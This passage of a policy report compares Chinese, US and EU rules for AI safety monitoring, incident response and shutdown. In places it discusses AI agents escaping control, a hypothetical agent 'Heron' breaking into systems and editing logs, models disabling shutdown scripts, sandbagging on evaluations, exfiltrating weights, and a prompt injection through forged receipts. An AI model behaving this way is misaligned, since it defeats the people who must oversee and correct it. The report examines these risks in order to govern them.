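| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
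| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, invading privacy, defamation | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure | 20 |

The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions in total and be updated monthly. To meet the main pass mark, at least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. A provider must also sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

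The standard requires two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions that the model should refuse and another of questions that it should answer. The second bank has to cover subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss anything political.

After release, providers must still monitor inputs for attacks, look for hidden backdoors, keep emergency measures ready and repeat the safety assessment after an important update. These duties overlap with the first two phases of TC260's guide and, as written, cover ordinary harms quite thoroughly. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions in the introduction to its translation whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release models so fast.

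The pass mark is poorly suited to severe dangers. A model asked 2,000 test questions could give 200 forbidden answers and still pass, and an insult to an occupation would count as much as a usable recipe for a nerve agent. Averaging makes sense when each harm is small, but a single usable answer about weapons may be enough for someone to cause severe harm.

### The Cybersecurity Law and ethics review

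In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added an article on AI. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. Concordia AI points out that the article sits in a chapter on "support and promotion" and creates no new obligations for developers. It does give the regulator a statutory basis for building a monitoring system, which helps because China has no general AI law.

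Ethics review starts earlier than the other duties because it applies to research. Trial measures from the Ministry of Science and Technology and other departments, in effect since December 2023, require institutions working in ethically sensitive areas of AI to submit projects to an ethics committee. Certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that carry safety or health risks, also need a second review by outside experts. These reviews could in principle stop a dangerous experiment before there is a product to file. However, ethics committees usually review written proposals, and a model's dangerous abilities often become apparent only after training.

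The ethics rules have since become more specific to AI. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao identifies AI ethics, agents and humanlike AI as three areas of new regulation in mid-2026, and sees a shift from broad principles towards detailed operational rules.

### The 2026 rules on agents

The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the joint guidelines on agents, formally the Implementation Opinions on agents, in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers them highly significant because Chinese regulators had not previously treated agents as a subject of governance in their own right. They are still policy guidance, and much of their purpose is growth. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*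 (2026), they are meant to carry forward the "AI+" policy. Security is one of the four areas of measures that the Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (2026) lists, alongside the foundations for development, applications and the innovation ecosystem.

A national standard that gives AI agents digital identities followed in June (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). It is meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. The identities could also help in an emergency. If a company uses agents from several suppliers and one starts deleting files, staff need to know which agent it is and whom to call.

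In November, twenty organisations led by CAICT, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, signed a voluntary pact on agents. The pact's eight measures, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), include security defences, verification of agents and faster deployment in industry, but not emergency response.

A binding rule on a narrower subject had a faster effect. Measures on humanlike AI that took effect on 15 July 2026 require safety assessments, among other things. They cover AI companions and similar services that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or customer service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Ten days before the measures took effect, Wency Chen reported in *Are we human?* (2026) that ByteDance's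 Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were disabling their customised humanlike agents. Nothing comparable seems to have followed the May guidelines for working agents, although these agents can do far more damage to a computer system than AI companions can.

Courts could give the guidance more force. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to liability for generative AI software, so a victim has to show both harm and fault by the provider. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the provider's duty of care. A company that had never held the drills in TC260's guide would presumably find it harder to show that it took care if its agent wrecked a customer's records.

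### OpenClaw, an early warning in practice

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. It runs continuously, makes its own decisions and can use a computer's files and programs as well as outside services. Zhang and colleagues describe what the authorities did about it:

- In February the National Vulnerability Database, which belongs to MIIT, warned of "blurred trust boundaries". Misleading instructions, a faulty configuration or a malicious takeover could cause the agent to do things that nobody had authorised.
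- In March China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete emails or core production data.
- Also in March, central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security.
- The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, advised organisations to monitor agents in real time for abnormal behaviour and to be ready to shut them down, trace the cause and fix it.

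The alerts worked fairly well as early warnings. They described specific failures and came from bodies that IT departments already listen to, and restrictions followed within weeks. None of this required a new AI agency. CNCERT's warning also covered a scenario with no attacker, in which the agent misunderstands an instruction. Such an error resembles loss of control on a small, recoverable scale.

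The prevention phase did much less. Local governments were already using the software by the time of the first warning. Article 17 may not have covered this use, because its duty falls on companies offering a service to the public, and an official who installs a free agent on an office computer is only a user. Chinese legal scholars and industry figures, in a *Science* article summarised by Concordia AI, describe the country's rules as focused on service providers, with exemptions for research and for open-sourcing models. The restrictions also applied only to the state sector. Private hospitals and power suppliers had the warnings and the alliance's advice but could ignore both.

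### Do the rules neglect catastrophe?

Zhang and colleagues argue that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and leave catastrophic risks largely uncovered. They are right about the binding rules and the standards used to apply them. None of the 31 risks is about helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. According to Concordia AI, TC260's emergency guide refers briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks but does not address other catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The consultancy Trivium China covered the guide under the headline *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), which leaves out the parts on data and cyberattacks.

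In the February 2024 predecessor to GB/T 45654, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. The final standard's requirements contain no such instruction. The preference for familiar harms seems to have lasted. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that an MIIT research centre began recruiting partners in July 2026 for a new safety benchmark with six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard.

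A content test measures how often a model produces forbidden text, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a determined person could achieve with the model's help. The content test may still catch some dangerous models, since a chatbot that explains how to spread a pathogen would presumably fail on terrorism or public health. But a polite model with a weak filter can do well on the content test and still do terribly on a dangerous-capability evaluation.

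Better counterevidence comes from outside the filing process. In November 2025 CAICT reported on fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk, partly out of concern that amateurs could use such models to produce complete attack code. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and cyber offence, though it published nothing. According to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the country's AI regulator flagged loss-of-control and AI-biology risks, and version 3.0 of TC260's framework followed within days. So some people in China test for catastrophic risks and some officials worry about them, but no rule requires companies to run the tests and act on the results. In an earlier Concordia AI survey, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any risk evaluation results.

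### Would frontier safety frameworks fill the first two phases?

Zhang and colleagues propose adding two requirements to the existing filing system. A company already has to submit documents about its training data, annotation and monitoring plans, and its model has to pass content tests. Under the proposal, the company would also submit a frontier safety framework that sets several capability thresholds above the current model's level and describes the safeguards planned for each. The model would also have to be tested for catastrophic risks, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations are one candidate for these tests. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or fix the safeguards for each level themselves.

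The proposal fits the four phases well. Thresholds and planned safeguards count as preparedness, and repeated capability tests count as monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare such tests to the instruments used to monitor earthquakes. The proposal is also politically modest, since it needs no new agency and Chinese regulators already accept numerical pass marks. A November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, also recommends thresholds and dangerous-capability tests before deployment.

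The weak point is that companies file only before a public release, while some of the worst behaviour in 2026 happened earlier, when developers were still testing their models. A company could train a dangerous model, use it internally for six months and file nothing. Zhang and colleagues want testing throughout development, but a regulator whose only sanction is to refuse a filing has little power over a company that isn't ready to release anything. Their alternative, writing the duty into a future AI law, would work better if the law applied it to training a sufficiently capable model. The law would also have to narrow the exemption for open models, since developers can't recall them once they are released.

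The earthquake comparison also covers only part of the second phase. A capability test shows what a model could do, but a company needs the live monitoring in TC260's guide to detect that a copy is deleting a customer's files, the sort of thing CNCERT warned about with OpenClaw. Frontier safety frameworks would therefore fill most of the first phase and about half of the second, and TC260 has already made a reasonable start on the other half.

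Zhang and colleagues accept that response and recovery need their own measures. They suggest cutting off access to a dangerous model or the hardware it needs, reporting the incident to the authorities, investigating it without blaming individuals, and rehearsing past near misses. They openly put prevention ahead of response, which is clearly right for an engineered pandemic. But the World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries found that incident reporting, emergency response and learning from incidents were among the gaps that stood out, so response capacity is weak too.

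China's current guide would only partly cover a case like that of Heron, the invented agent that broke into a neighbouring system. Staff would probably classify the event as a cyberattack, and it would be sensible to suspend the service, preserve the logs and report the event. But cyberattack drills are designed for outside intruders, and Heron is the company's own product, which may have legitimate passwords and permission to edit the logs. TC260 could close this gap without waiting for a law by adding an agent that escapes control to the guide's examples, with a corresponding severity level and drill.

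## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in the United States

The main American federal guidance on AI risk is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary list of what any organisation building, buying or using AI should have in place. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and standards, published it in January 2023, following a law that Congress had passed in 2020. The framework applies to a program that scores loan applications as much as to a frontier model, and each organisation decides for itself how good its arrangements have to be. Unlike TC260's emergency guide, which gives Chinese companies ten categories and four levels for sorting an incident, it has no incident categories or levels.

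### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These contain 19 categories and 72 outcomes, most of which describe a state of affairs, such as "mechanisms are in place", rather than give an instruction. The govern function covers the whole organisation, while the other three usually concern a particular system.

| Function | Categories | Outcomes | What the organisation produces |
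|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, an inventory of AI systems, named responsibilities, staff training |
| Map | 5 | 18 | A description of the system's purpose and limits, a risk tolerance, estimates of likely harm |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Test results, monitoring data, a record of risks that nobody could measure |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | A decision to proceed or stop, plans for response and shutdown, records of incidents |

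Organisations can choose the outcomes that suit them and work on them in almost any order, since NIST stresses that the framework is not a checklist. NIST expects most to start with the govern function and then move to map.

### A refund agent at a bank

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to settle disputed card payments. Under the framework's *govern* function, the bank adds the agent to its inventory, makes the head of card services responsible for it and records who may suspend it, including outside working hours. Another company supplies the underlying model, so the bank also needs a plan in case that model fails.

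Under the *map* function, staff describe the agent's job and its limits. The agent may read a complaint, look up the payment and refund up to $200. A person approves larger refunds. The bank will tolerate one wrong refund in 200, but no access to accounts outside the dispute. Staff estimate what could go wrong, partly from public reports of incidents elsewhere, and managers make an initial decision about whether to continue.

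Under *measure*, the bank runs the agent on 5,000 old disputes whose correct outcome it already knows. The agent gets 15 wrong, which is within the tolerance. Colleagues who didn't build it then upload forged receipts containing hidden instructions, and one receipt causes the agent to open a stranger's account. The bank tightens the permissions and repeats the test. It also records what it couldn't measure, such as how quickly fraudsters will adapt.

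Under *manage*, the head of card services approves the launch, documents the residual risk and signs off a response plan. Three months later, refunds triple within an hour because a fraud ring has found wording that tricks the agent. An alert reaches the duty manager, who revokes the agent's payment credentials and hands the open disputes to staff. The bank informs the affected customers and the model's supplier, and adds the wording to its tests.

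The bank did well, but it chose every number itself. A rival that tolerated one wrong refund in 20 and read its alerts once a week could claim to have achieved the same outcomes.

### Warning, response and the off switch

All four of the duties that concern frontier AI were already in NIST's text in 2023, scattered across the functions.

| Duty | Outcomes | What NIST asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | MEASURE 2.4 and 3.1 | Monitoring "when in production"; tracking of "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" |
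| Security assessment | MEASURE 2.6, MANAGE 1.1 | Evidence that residual risk is within the tolerance and that the system "can fail safely"; a decision on whether to proceed |
| Emergency response | GOVERN 4.3, MANAGE 2.3, 4.1 and 4.3 | Practices for "identification of incidents, and information sharing"; recovery from "a previously unknown risk"; word to the people affected |
| Controllability | MAP 3.5, MANAGE 2.4 | Documented human oversight; the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that misbehaves |

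MANAGE 2.4 is stronger than it first appears because it covers people as well as technical mechanisms. Under it, someone must be responsible for switching the system off and must understand that they are. Carlucci and colleagues could not determine from public material who holds that power at frontier developers.

The framework's strongest sentence is in the introductory part, outside the 72 outcomes. Where severe harm is happening or imminent, or "catastrophic risks are present", NIST writes that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks. NIST published this sixteen months before companies made a similar promise in Seoul. However, it doesn't define a catastrophic risk or name anyone who should check for one.

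### What the generative AI profile added

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST published its generative AI profile, titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, in July 2024 on President Biden's orders. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including confidently stated falsehoods, easier cyberattacks and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The profile then suggests actions over about 35 pages, mostly on four subjects, including pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure.

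Testing before release is difficult because the same model can end up in a children's tutor or a law firm. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes this difficulty and NIST's admission that current tests may be inadequate. The suggested actions are more concrete than anything in the 2023 text. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds a system must meet before anyone approves its release, and that they have a plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk. For incidents, it suggests agreeing on the minimum contents of a report, such as the system involved, the date, a description and the people affected, and deciding in advance which events justify deactivation. In the bank, that could mean a rule that the duty manager suspends the agent whenever refunds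 double within an hour, so nobody has to debate the decision at the time.

Organisations still set their own thresholds, and the profile has two gaps in its coverage of frontier AI. NIST left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, so an AI system escaping human control isn't among the twelve risks it lists. NIST also relied on studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots gave would-be makers of biological weapons little more help than a search engine would. By 2025, several developers were adding safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would provide serious help.

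### Revisions since the AI Action Plan

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST repeats this instruction in a notice above the online text. A revised version is "in progress", but AI Era's reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* found no public draft by April 2026.

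The deletions would mostly affect passages like GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity. The outcomes on monitoring, incidents and shutdown don't mention the banned subjects, so they should remain. The instruction also doesn't require anything new on frontier models or agents, where a text from January 2023 most needs work.

NIST is instead adding new material to supplement the old text. AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* lists a December 2025 draft cybersecurity profile for AI and an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. If the data stays exclusive, developers can't train on the questions, which removes one common reason for misleadingly high scores.

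Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is adding the term "super intelligence" to its communications. Its newest drafts refer to "SI systems", which include the AI systems that companies already use.

### Agents, at NIST and at Berkeley

In February 2026 NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. In keynote slides for a summit of the American National Standards Institute that year, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. AI Era's *NIST AI 600-1* describes the initiative as a first sign that guidance on agents would follow, but found no agent profile announced or scheduled in early 2026. The most relevant product since then is a draft classification of attacks on agent systems and defences against them, which NIST (2026) opened for comment on 9 November. It should help the bank with forged receipts, but it will be less useful when an agent goes wrong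 without being attacked, because it focuses on attacks.

Six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity were the first to extend NIST's four functions to agents, in a 67-page profile published in February 2026. The profile, as described by the trade publication PPC Land (2026), grades autonomy from L0, where a person directly controls the system, to L5, where the user only watches. At L4 and L5, an agent needs an emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions.

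The shutdown procedure is what NIST's text most obviously lacks:

1. Monitoring software compares the agent's actions with its authorised scope and with preset risk thresholds.
2. If the agent crosses one, the software shuts it down automatically, in whole or in part depending on the severity. The bank's agent might lose the power to make refunds but keep the power to read complaints.
3. A manual shutdown remains available as a last resort, with safeguards to stop the agent from getting round it.
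4. Staff investigate the cause and make repairs before they switch anything back on.

The Berkeley researchers also want automatic alerts for near misses and want organisations to add incidents to public databases. If nobody can follow an agent's reasoning well enough, they recommend assuming that it is untrustworthy and confining it accordingly. This default is sensible, given that models broke out of test environments in the past year.

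The profile acknowledges that agents can act faster than people can review, that methods for detecting deception are immature, and that managing agents' risks costs more than managing those of an ordinary model. It also notes that competition may lead companies to skimp on this work. The profile comes from a university centre, which can't oblige anyone to follow it, although PPC Land often writes that it "mandates" things.

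### CAISI and the testing of frontier models

NIST's framework leaves testing to the organisations that use it. The government's own testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the Action Plan tasked NIST with building evaluations related to national security and checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

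A larger scheme followed in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, NIST was one of several agencies that had to design the arrangement by 1 August. On 3 August an official announced that the tests, which measure hacking ability, were final. Rozen (2026) could not get details about the metrics or how the government would report results for *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

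Thirty days is a useful period for finding dangerous hacking skills, and a government agency can test against classified threats that a company doesn't know about. But an early warning has to reach people who can act on it, and if the results stay inside the government and the developer, the bank's security team learns nothing from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related argument that the country shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence.

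CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House had also asked its staff to report there informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes the centre as a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

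One argument for the move is that the White House can bring in the intelligence agencies more easily than a standards institute can. But the value of an outside assessment depends on the assessor's freedom to report unfavorable findings, and officials who want American companies to outcompete foreign rivals have a reason to prefer favorable ones.

### Is guidance without numbers worth having?

Critics of the federal approach object that it contains no thresholds or deadlines and that nobody enforces it. The framework's text supports these objections. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". MEASURE 2.6 calls for organisations to measure how fast they respond to failures, but includes no suggested response time. NIST also concedes that using the framework won't by itself create the right incentives.

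Three years of use haven't filled the gaps either. CAISI held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release, and NIST's (2026) report on them records repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring. MANAGE 4.1 has called for plans for such monitoring since 2023, so at least some organisations evidently didn't know how to carry it out.

The same argument continues over the new model reviews, which are voluntary. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, and the sponsors of a Senate bill want Congress to make them mandatory. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck offers a legal explanation for the current approach,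 calling voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress.

Defenders of the framework reply that organisations adopt a common vocabulary because it is flexible, and that laws and contracts can make it binding later. There is decent evidence for the first claim. The Berkeley researchers built on NIST's functions instead of inventing their own. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the generative AI profile, item by item, to an existing industry catalogue of security controls. A company that already uses the catalogue can see which of NIST's outcomes it has covered, though the mapping doesn't show how many companies have done so.

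AI Era cites provisions in Colorado and Texas law that offer some legal protection to companies following the framework. The evidence on contracts is thinner. The Berkeley profile advises buyers to write safeguards for agents into their procurement contracts, but this advice doesn't show that any have done so. The mechanism is still plausible. The bank could require its supplier to cut off a faulty model within five minutes, which would give MANAGE 2.4 a deadline and a party who could sue.

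Borrowing from the NIST framework works less well when a legislature adopts its terms without adding numerical limits. A company with a high risk tolerance and slow alerts can follow NIST's process, so a law that rewards following the process may protect that company along with more careful ones.

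## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice for the most capable models

Unlike NIST's framework, the European Union's AI Act sets deadlines and fines for developers of the most capable models. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a company can meet the strictest of these duties. Neither document sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Companies propose their own limits, and people disagree about how much the AI Office could do if a limit were too loose.

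### Which models pose systemic risk

The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". This risk is specific to the most advanced models. It significantly affects the EU market, health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread widely as other companies build on the model.

Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, a model can qualify in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capability or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

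As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. A model with half the parameters trained on the same text would be well under it. The European Commission estimates in its guidance that such a training run costs tens of millions, and only a handful of companies currently develop models with systemic risk.

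Training compute is a crude measure of danger, because a company with better methods can get the same abilities from fewer operations. But a developer can estimate it before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. To allow for errors, the Act lets a developer contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. Publishing the weights brings no exemption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

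### Article 55 and Article 73

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55* gives developers of these models four duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from developing, releasing or using it.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
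- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are separate from those for high-risk AI systems, though people often confuse the two. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or medicine. They can be fairly simple and needn't contain a general-purpose model. Article 73 sets out the incident rules for these systems.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
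|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| To whom | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Usually the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | Two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

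Suppose a company builds a hospital triage tool on Heron, the fictional agent introduced earlier, and a patient dies after the tool ranks her case as minor. The company reports the death to the national authority under Article 73. If Heron is large enough to pose systemic risk, its developer reports the model's part in the death to the AI Office under Article 55.

The draft guidance in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) covers only the toolmaker's duty. Latham & Watkins recommends that companies subject to both sets of rules align their reporting where possible. To preserve evidence, the toolmaker also must not alter the system while investigating in a way that could obscure the cause before it tells the authorities.

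### From framework to release

Article 55 is too general for an engineer to follow. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands it into ten commitments. CSET called this chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Code's other two chapters deal with transparency and copyright.

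If Heron's developer has signed the Code, it starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's name for a frontier safety framework. In it, the company describes and justifies its risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier and the points during development when it will run extra tests. The company also assigns responsibilities and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far.

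The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The AI Office could therefore have only about a week to read a first framework before Heron's release.

**Trigger points.** The extra tests provide early warning. At each trigger point, the company runs lighter checks, such as automated question sets, and a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment. Companies can define the points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or new tools. For Heron, sensible choices would be every doubling of training compute, the first day staff use it internally and the first time it can reach the internet. These checks needn't meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, so the company can run them often.

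Before releasing a model, the developer carries out a full assessment. Every assessment must cover four risks named in the Code, and the developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or democratic processes.

| Risk | What the Code covers | What Heron's testers might check |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to obtain | Do novices get further in a harmless laboratory task with Heron's help? |
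| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Does Heron disable a shutdown script, or behave better when it recognises a test? |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Can Heron break into a practice network by itself? |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or senior decision-makers | Do long conversations with Heron change people's views without their noticing? |

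This definition of loss of control is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. Even a model that sometimes ignores a shutdown command would be relevant.

Evaluators must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and they must guard against the model underperforming on purpose. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than a model that has already met the Code's criteria, or unless the company searched early for outside evaluators and found nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable because the field is small, but it could reward a half-hearted search. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring the company to treat the missing evaluation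 as a possible source of extra uncertainty.

For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case tests are weak, the model later improves or safeguards fail.

Suppose tier 2 for biology begins when novices working with the model complete half the steps of a harmless substitute task. Novices working with Heron complete 35%. The developer adds ten percentage points because its testers may have missed some of Heron's ability, and five more to allow for improvements after release. This puts Heron at 50%, so the developer treats it as tier 2 and adds the safeguards it planned for that tier. It then tests whether those safeguards work and decides whether it can accept the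 remaining risk.

If the company does not find the model's risks acceptable, it may not proceed. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers further development and use as well as release, so the company can't comply by keeping the model for its own staff.

Security is part of the same decision. The company has to specify which attackers it will defend against, including a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also consider insiders, which under the Code include AI models. One measure listed in the Code is running models in sandboxes so that they can't copy out their own weights.

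**The model report.** The developer must give the AI Office a report by the day of release that justifies the decision to proceed and lists the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The samples are useful because they help a regulator see whether the model failed a task or the test software crashed. The developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim version. The developer generally updates the reports for its most capable models every six months.

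After releasing a model, the developer keeps looking for evidence that its decision to release it was wrong. It can collect user feedback, pay people who find faults, and watch forums and malware collections for signs of misuse. It also has to give independent evaluators free access to the model, usually including a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

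The chapter gives less guidance on what to do when monitoring finds a problem. The Code names loss of control as a risk, but its examples of safety measures don't include a shutdown mechanism. The chapter also doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, whereas TC260's emergency guide at least calls for drills.

### How quickly a company must report

The Code is much more exact about reporting. It replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the harm.

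| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

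The reporting period begins when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The Code allows departures from the deadlines only in exceptional circumstances. Companies have more time to report a death than a cyberattack, which makes some sense if the purpose is containment, since an attack on one company's computers can spread to others within hours.

The initial report has to contain seven items, to the best of the company's knowledge:

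1. When the incident started and ended, at least approximately.
2. The harm and who suffered it.
3. The chain of events.
4. Which model was involved.
5. What material is available on the model's part in the incident.
6. What the company has done or intends to do.
7. What, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The developer would probably have to report Heron's intrusion into a neighbouring system to the AI Office within five days. The last item could be the most useful to others, for instance if the developer recommended alerting every business that stores passwords where an agent can read them.

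The company sends an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report adds a root cause analysis, which covers the model's inputs and outputs and the safeguards that failed, and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

The Code sets no separate reporting deadline for near misses. A near miss can still be grounds for updating the model report, and if it suggests that the model's risks are unacceptable, the company has to reassess its framework. The Code does not treat reporting an incident as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat less reluctant to report early.

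### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but its safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but as a signatory it has to write one for the AI Office if it develops such a model. The public might still see only a summary, since the Code requires publication only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks.

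xAI signed the safety chapter alone. It objected to the copyright rules as overreach and said that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list either.

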